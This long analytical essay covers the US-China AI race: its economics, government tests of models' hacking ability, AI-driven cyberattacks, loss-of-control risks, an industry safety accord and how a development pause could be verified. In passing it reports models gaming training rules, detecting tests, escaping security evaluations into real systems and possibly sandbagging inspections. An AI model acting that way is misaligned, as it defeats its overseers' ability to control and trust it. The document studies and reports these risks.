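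Electrification is a good precedent for a productivity J-curve, but the pattern is hard to test early on. Weak productivity is consistent with both the initial dip and a technology that doesn't help much. The survey of executives is better evidence because it covers individual firms, though executives may not notice small gains and their forecasts may be wrong.

Even those modest forecasts imply large benefits for users. An extra 0.8% of American output would be worth about $270 billion a year, two and a half times the combined annualized third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the executives are right, most of the money will go to the firms that use AI well, as the second view predicts. A Chinese or German firm could get similar gains from a model that cost it very little.

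The evidence so far fits the first view on revenue and, less clearly, the second on prices. It doesn't show which is right about growth, because neither leadership nor adoption has yet had a large measured effect. The first view would be much stronger if AI-assisted research kept raising the value of the newest models faster than followers could copy them.

### Who loses if the spending stops?

Furman's model suggests that if data centre construction ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which wouldn't be a recession. Economists at the University of Hawaii similarly concluded that without the boom the country would be growing more slowly but wouldn't be in recession, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). The damage could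 be worse if lenders to AI companies got into trouble, a kind of problem the Fed's model handles badly.

American shareholders would lose most directly, along with construction workers and developers that depend on new investment. Foreign suppliers would also lose a large share of the orders, because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. One percentage point of American GDP is about $340 billion a year.

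Taiwan, which makes processors, and South Korea, which makes memory chips, have gained the most as suppliers. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7% in 2025, largely because of exports of chips and AI servers. The Netherlands also gains through ASML. These countries earn money whichever American developer is ahead, without training a frontier model themselves. But their economies are small and depend heavily on a few customers' spending plans.

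Memory makers gain partly at the expense of people who buy electronics. The New York Fed (2026) found that AI companies' demand has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that the increase is reaching consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues say the effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation. If AI companies stopped this spending, memory makers would suffer, but people buying phones and laptops would probably pay less.

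## What are the security stakes?

The race to build frontier AI has had little measured effect on economic growth, but its effect on security is easier to see. The best evidence is on cyberattacks. Government testers have measured how well models break into networks, and criminals are already using AI to do it. Armed forces use frontier models too, though outsiders can rarely tell how much they gain. The most serious claims are that racing could start a war or end with people losing control of AI, but these concern systems nobody has built yet.

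### How good are Chinese models at hacking?

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 two hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each weakness into an attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code, which gives an attacker control. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where the model starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

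| | Leading American models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Weaknesses turned into full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to a criminal who is willing to attack any of many companies. At 10% per attempt, the chance of breaking into at least one of ten similar networks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

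Real networks should be harder to attack than this one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had planted. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests on it and based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular reached a similar result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

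The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the comparison doesn't show how much help an attacker could get from those models. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. It may therefore be more useful to a criminal without special access, even though it is the weaker model.

### Why the lag sets the defenders' deadline

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer network attacks, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of a February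 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The seven-month figure is the less certain of the two because UK AISI has few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag matters so much because a developer can't take back an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban the user, repair a safeguard that fails or withdraw the model. All of this depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model privately and share copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because people with the weights can often undo it with a little more training.

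Suppose a closed model can first find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in June. Defenders with access to the closed model have five months to find and fix such flaws in their own systems. Restricted releases such as Mythos Preview's leave most organisations without that access, so they have to wait for software companies to send them fixes.

A clear example of this deadline passing came in December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, although neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight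 AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42.

Mythos 5 is one of the two models the US government cut off in June. By November, anyone with enough chips could download and run a Chinese model about as good at these attacks. The American controls on Mythos could give defenders a few extra months, but they couldn't permanently prevent attackers from getting this ability.

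Closed frontier models have improved since June. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start.

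OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This could happen sooner, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra also solved the test, or later, if chip shortages keep delaying Chinese releases.

### What attackers have done since September

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to models, including closed ones, so open models are only part of the cause.

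The most common of these programs is Artex, which its makers designed for testing a company's own defences. It directs a model through an attack, from finding the target's exposed systems to copying out data. Artex was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), warned on 5 December that attackers had been using such tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. (The "super intelligence" in the title is ordinary AI. An executive order makes the FBI use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

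The spread of Artex also shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies. GitHub, a site for sharing software, stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the takedown, although some belong to researchers and security testers.

So far, AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC found attackers exploiting only known kinds of weakness, and thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it saw. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. People still choose the targets. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of attacks, and neither agency has published how often attackers used each model. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the rise comes from Chinese models, or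 how much would have happened anyway with Artex and a stolen account for a closed model.

British officials were still saying on 3 November that experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the record number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Yet attacks have risen since September. Perhaps most attackers don't need newly discovered flaws, because so many systems still have old ones, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection.

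Defenders can use the same models, and software companies have been releasing patches at record rates. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defence isn't yet reliable enough (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's records.

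### What armed forces do with frontier models

Public evidence of military use is patchier. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it began offering Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's role is unclear. Later that month the department moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

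Chinese military researchers have used American models as well as Chinese ones. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. In 2025 it reported on a combat-support vehicle that used DeepSeek's models, and on researchers in Xi'an who said a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said the same work would take human planners 48 hours, but the system's speed doesn't show whether its assessments were good.

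The use of AI for espionage is better documented. In November 2025 Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. China's government couldn't officially buy Claude, a closed model, so a country's spies don't necessarily need its own developers to lead in AI.

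None of these cases shows that the country with the better model would win a war. Forecasts of decisive superiority usually assume abilities that no military has demonstrated, such as finding every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or building a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence were behind them. A lead of six to nine months also matters less in war than in software, because militaries take years to buy equipment and train people to use it. It could matter much more in cyber operations, where a new model can be useful within days.

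In cryptography, a commercial finding quickly became a state concern. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings, which they didn't consider an immediate threat to the public. A code-breaking method is valuable to a spy agency only while few others know it, and endangers the agency's own country if a rival finds it. A pause in America would keep the method secret only if no developer elsewhere was close to finding it.

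### Could the race itself be the main danger?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States would risk losing to China, provoking a war, and losing control of AI altogether if it raced to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same view.

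The danger of losing is a reason for the United States not to race only if China would otherwise stay out. If China is already racing, an American withdrawal would make defeat more likely. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the story that it is came mostly from people in the United States, especially in the technology industry. Their view fits China's emphasis on spreading AI through industry, but it relies on what Chinese officials say and do in public, and a secret programme might look the same from outside. Chinese companies could also reach superintelligence without their government having made it a goal.

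A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to react faster. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike. But several nuclear powers have recently promised to keep humans in control. Rivals might also misjudge each other's strength, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States differ so widely that both governments could expect to win.

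A state that expects to fall behind for good might also attack while it still can. Suppose the rival has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage, which would cost the state L. An attack has a probability q of preventing this and an expected cost C, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

q × p × L > C.

If p is 10% and q is 30%, an attack is justified only if losing the race would be more than 33 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If the rival's AI is visibly improving itself and p rises to 90%, with q unchanged, losing would have to be only about four times as bad. If the likely retaliation is as bad as losing the race, an attack is not justified at any values of p and q.

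The main objection to the preventive-war argument is that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps their estimate of p low. Rendall and colleagues still don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, more dangerous.

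Sabotage is more plausible than open attack because it takes fewer resources and the attacker can deny it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres, could deter any country from making a bid for dominance. Deterrence requires rivals to notice the bid in time, which is hard when developers use new models in-house before releasing them. The damage also has to last, but a developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere could resume work once it found enough chips.

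Of the security risks, losing control of AI has the worst possible outcome but also depends on the most assumptions. Developers would have to build AI far more capable than people, its goals would have to conflict with human ones, and people would have to fail to notice or correct this in time. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes losing control more likely by leaving less time for safety research, encouraging secrecy and letting the least cautious developer set the pace.

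Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. Models sometimes knowingly break rules to score better in training, and many can tell when they are being tested. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly through simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that current safeguards can fail. People detected and stopped them, but might not be able to do so with a much more capable system. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Such an AI might still fail to take control.

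### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of racing reply that if a careful country slows down, a less careful one will build advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of that lead to work on safety when the danger is greatest and then negotiate from strength.

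This assumes that the leader is more careful. American developers publish more safety testing, and DeepSeek's early models were much easier to misuse. But an American company's model broke into Hugging Face, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator as easily as a Chinese one.

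The lead also has to last while the leader pauses for safety research. If American developers stopped today, a lead of six to nine months might give them about that long, or more if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could learn enough in that time. The leader must also be willing to stop, even though companies would lose revenue and officials would fear that China was closer than it looked. Finally, China would have to refrain from attacking, even though Aschenbrenner's plan gives it a strong reason to fear the result.

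Aschenbrenner is right that unilateral restraint achieves little against a rival that won't slow down, and the shrinking lag in cyber capabilities shows how soon a follower can make a dangerous ability available to everyone. But a country can make a rival's AI safer without giving up its lead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for controlling AI for the same reason. However, some of those methods, such as better ways to make a model follow instructions, would also make the rival's AI more useful.

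## Can the competitors agree to slow down?

Rivals can share safety methods without slowing down. A limit on speed is harder to agree on, because each side gives up something valuable and has to trust the others to do the same. By early December 2026, American companies had signed a safety accord but hadn't adopted a limit on speed, and were arguing about how to measure one. President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

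### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The document fills two pages, including the one with the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

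1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of the controls.
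4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

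Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator that depends on a company for work has a reason not to upset it. Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but the text provides only for a committee at each company, made up of its own directors.

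This secrecy makes it hard to tell what the companies have done since. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the kind of outside check the accord describes, but the investigation took months and probably began before the signing. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within seven weeks of signing, which the accord allows.

### A limit based on predicting text

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared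 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-meaning AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

The suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eight days earlier he had proposed limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is another way of writing the loss that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models, and a lower figure means better predictions:

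perplexity = e^loss.

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Between those two points, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, which means that the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Because a small change in loss goes with a large change in ability, companies would have to set a limit on loss precisely, and they would have to do it soon. At the rate of improvement since February, OpenAI would pass a limit 0.05 below its current loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the earlier rate.

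Under Pachocki's plan, developers wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Neither his essay nor Altman and Brockman's provides for an outside check.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from training after the base model was finished, mostly reinforcement learning. Kaplan argued that if developers capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, and "that may be a more dangerous path". His concern seems reasonable, because models have sometimes learned to score well by breaking rules.

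A company could also game the measure by leaving certain kinds of code out of pretraining. The model would then do worse on a test made of that code without being much weaker elsewhere.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests its models on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits the same file into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10. The second model predicts the file slightly better despite its higher average, because its total loss is 220 and the first model's is 225. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens, and an outside body could test every model on the same secret text. But neither change would make the measure reflect reinforcement learning.

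Published loss curves could still serve as a warning. Each company's curve shows when that company speeds up, even if nobody can compare its level with a rival's. That could help sustain restraint, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can depend on rivals noticing an acceleration in time. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan wants evaluators embedded in the companies, who could also see training that doesn't affect perplexity.

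Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would spread that burden among competitors, but it would have to cover more than the companies that signed the accord. Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

### The problem with competition law

OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". A private deal of this kind could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat deals between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal almost automatically. A promise to delay better models closely resembles a limit on output. Even exchanging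 training plans and release dates is risky, since rivals could use the information to avoid competing on price.

Safety isn't a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

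Agreements on safety standards have a better chance in court. Under American law, courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating rules on research pace and safety differently from deals on prices or output. He also notes that companies doing less research could use the spare chips to serve customers, who would get more of today's models but wait longer for better ones. It is unclear whether customers would be better off overall, so a company couldn't be sure of winning.

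To reduce the risk, the companies can lawfully lobby together for a law that sets the limit, or ask Congress for an exemption. They can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan, although customers could still sue. A law would be the best solution because it would bind companies that refused to join.

The Trump administration may be reluctant to help competitors agree to slow down. *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI. His reason was that at least five frontier developers kept overtaking each other, which he called "a blessing". A limit on speed would be meant to slow that competition, so his case against intervening may not extend to companies that want to cooperate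 on one.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American companies can't slow the whole frontier for long if Chinese developers keep going. The two governments have taken small steps toward cooperation. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because it didn't limit any company or require inspections.

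Diplomacy in 2026 has produced little that would slow anyone down. At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials made no specific commitments on distillation. By late September there was a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, TechSpot reported. Such warnings could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but they wouldn't limit development. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi.

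The refusal fits Trump's broader position. Basu says Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

China says it wants more international governance of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's proposals emphasise common standards and sharing technology with poorer countries, but don't include a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. They would also benefit China, which is short of advanced chips and wants other countries to use its open models.

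International summits have moved away from limits too. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley Declaration's focus on safety with the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which favours "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the American position.

### What inspectors could count

A binding limit must apply to something inspectors can count. Chips, electricity and large training runs are more promising candidates than models' abilities, because a country could make its models underperform in tests.

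Even chips are hard to count precisely enough to rule out a hidden training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about ten times as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, it would take about 18,000 H800 chips six months. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 36 times as many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The run would need about 26 megawatts of power, less than a tenth of the power at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, so inspectors couldn't rely on satellites to find it.

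New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because only a few factories can make them. But inspectors would first have to establish how many chips each country already has, and estimates for China range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. They would also have to keep lowering the limit on compute for training runs. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, developers could reach the same ability after two years with an eighth of the compute.

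A 2025 paper from RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six ways to check how a country uses its chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. The idea is that several independent checks are hard to defeat at the same time. But many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat.

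One way to use such a device would be to record a digital fingerprint of the data passing between the chips. The operator declares what job the chips are doing, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of it on a computer that both countries trust. If the fingerprints don't match, the chips were doing something else. Suppose 5% of the pieces are false. The chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is

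0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

Inspectors could therefore check a large data centre without rerunning most of its work, but only if they know that the data centre exists.

### Why an agreement could run out of time

Catching a country that breaks a pause agreement is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while continuing safety research. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other country catches it in time and resumes frontier development.

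If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which gives p ≥ 32%.

Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it. But in this example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most either country would pay for.

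The time available to respond depends on how fast a secret programme could overtake the paused leader. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because Gan assumes that the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer.

Even if both countries keep the pause, their compute keeps growing. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but each has to monitor the other more closely. Once the time falls below 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. That happens in the 19th month of the pause:

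| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in an open race | 2.9 |
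| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

The last two rows conflict, because a follower that expects to do badly gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, while a follower with equal compute can catch up too quickly. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement harder for China to accept, but easier to enforce because they slow a secret Chinese programme.

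The months in the table are only illustrative. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and the 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Under that group's own plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than the main example allows. In this model, the two countries could remove the time limit on a pause by also freezing their stocks of chips, but then companies would struggle to serve more customers.

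The possible benefits are large but just as uncertain. In Gan's simulation, a joint 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Those figures apply if the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes developing its most advanced AI. If the danger lasts until both countries have finished, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

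Extreme danger also weakens the threat that holds the agreement together, which is to resume racing if the other side cheats. When Gan puts the simulation's risks into the agreement model, a leader that catches the follower cheating at the start of the pause would rather stay behind than restart such a deadly race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold until about month ten.

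### The comparison with nuclear arms control

The START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is the closest precedent for this kind of agreement. It limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules. Each side declared where its weapons were, and the other could inspect the sites at short notice. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment that treated collecting information as separate from judging whether cheating would matter and having time to respond, and an AI agreement would need all three.

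The comparison fits in one important way. The two countries distrusted each other, but both wanted to avoid the same disaster. They didn't have to agree about politics, and each could check much of what the other declared.

But missiles are much easier to limit than AI. The same chips can run a model for a bank in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon, whereas missiles have no civilian customers. Hiding a few dozen missiles would barely have changed a balance of thousands, but one hidden training run might produce the best model in the world. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but watching a developer delete a model wouldn't rule out another copy of its weights on a few hard drives.

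An inspector in an AI data centre might also learn about military work or find a way to steal a model. Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. His own estimates of monitoring costs do not include this risk.

The treaty also set equal limits for two countries with similar arsenals. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so equal limits would mostly constrain the United States, while a freeze would preserve its lead. Soviet and American negotiators took nine years to finish START I, but missiles changed slowly enough that its limits still made sense. If AI talks took that long, negotiators would be setting limits for models that were years out of date.
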